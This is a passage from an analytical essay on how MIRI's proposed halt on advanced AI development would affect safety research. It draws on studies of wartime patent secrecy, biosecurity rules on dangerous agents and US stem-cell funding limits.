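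Researchers could still do a lot with existing models, which already show plenty of bad behaviour. They could look for its causes inside a model, test ways of detecting it, or try to train it away. The limit of 10^22 FLOP would let them train a 70-billion-weight model on about 24 billion more word fragments without approval, which is enough for most experiments of this kind. Getting access to the best closed models would be a greater obstacle, since the draft doesn't require companies to open them to outside researchers.

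The more serious limit is that researchers under a halt couldn't build more advanced systems to study. MIRI itself believes the hardest alignment problems will appear only in those systems. Researchers might spend decades solving the problems of today's models and still not know whether their solutions would work on an ASI.

Still, the extra time could easily outweigh the lost speed. Suppose that without a halt, a company would build ASI in three years, and that the halt would slow safety research to a fifth of its present rate. Researchers would need 15 years to do as much as they could have done in three years without the halt, and after 30 years they would have done twice as much. This treats every year of research as equally useful, which overstates the benefit of the halt if researchers learn most from new models. But it also leaves out researchers who would move into safety from other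 fields. At ICLR's proportions, if half the researchers displaced under the narrow reading did so, the safety field would grow by about 85%.

In the staged version of MIRI's proposed agreement, governments would use the halt to direct research toward alignment and other problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence. Before lifting the restrictions, they might require the field to build a record of solving alignment problems over years, and then require a single, internationally monitored development project. This would let researchers cautiously test their ideas on stronger systems. The draft would serve its purpose better if it also gave safety researchers a way to get approval for restricted work, use secure facilities, and share results among themselves.

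### What earlier restrictions did to research

Evidence from the Second World War suggests that sharing within a trusted group matters. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied the US Patent Office's wartime secrecy orders. The office issued more than 11,000, covering about one in 25 patent applications, a far larger share than today. Officials lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months.

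Gross used this difference to measure the effect of longer secrecy, comparing secret patents with others in the same field and year. Among secret patents by inventors without government research contracts, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. In another of his estimates, they received about 1.65 times as many citations. He found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask for permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it.

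The orders also changed what companies worked on. Companies with a high proportion of secret applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, long after most of the secrecy had ended. Small companies and those without government contracts reacted most. Some may have kept inventing and stopped applying for patents, but Gross thinks the pattern among small firms is evidence of a change in research.

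For one company, he could also check whether products reached customers. He searched five editions of the catalogue of Du Pont, a chemical maker, for 572 terms that first appeared in wartime chemical patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition. Almost no terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

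Gross also found that the secrecy worked. New terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in other patents or in print until after the war. MIRI would count the missing follow-on inventions as a success, because its ban is meant to slow such work. The companies that abandoned a whole field better illustrate the risk of collateral damage, since they presumably gave up harmless projects along with sensitive ones. The comparison is limited because war isn't a normal time for research, the citation records begin only in 1947, and most of the orders lasted a few years at most, while MIRI's halt might last for decades.

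Research on dangerous germs is a closer match for Controlled work, which scientists may continue under supervision. In 2001 and 2002, Congress tightened the rules on who could handle anthrax, Ebola and similar agents. In 2010, Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change, with a less regulated bacterium as a baseline. The number of papers and authors went up, because the government was also spending much more on biodefence. But each paper took roughly two to five times as much funding as before, and scientists left the field more often. If monitoring had a similar effect on AI, safety research classed as Controlled could continue but would need a much larger budget.

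Researchers can sometimes get around a national restriction by working with people abroad. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American output in the field fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly in the first two years. It then recovered, largely through elite universities and scientists with foreign partners. MIRI's agreement would prevent researchers from using such partnerships for Banned Research, because every member country would have to prohibit the same work.
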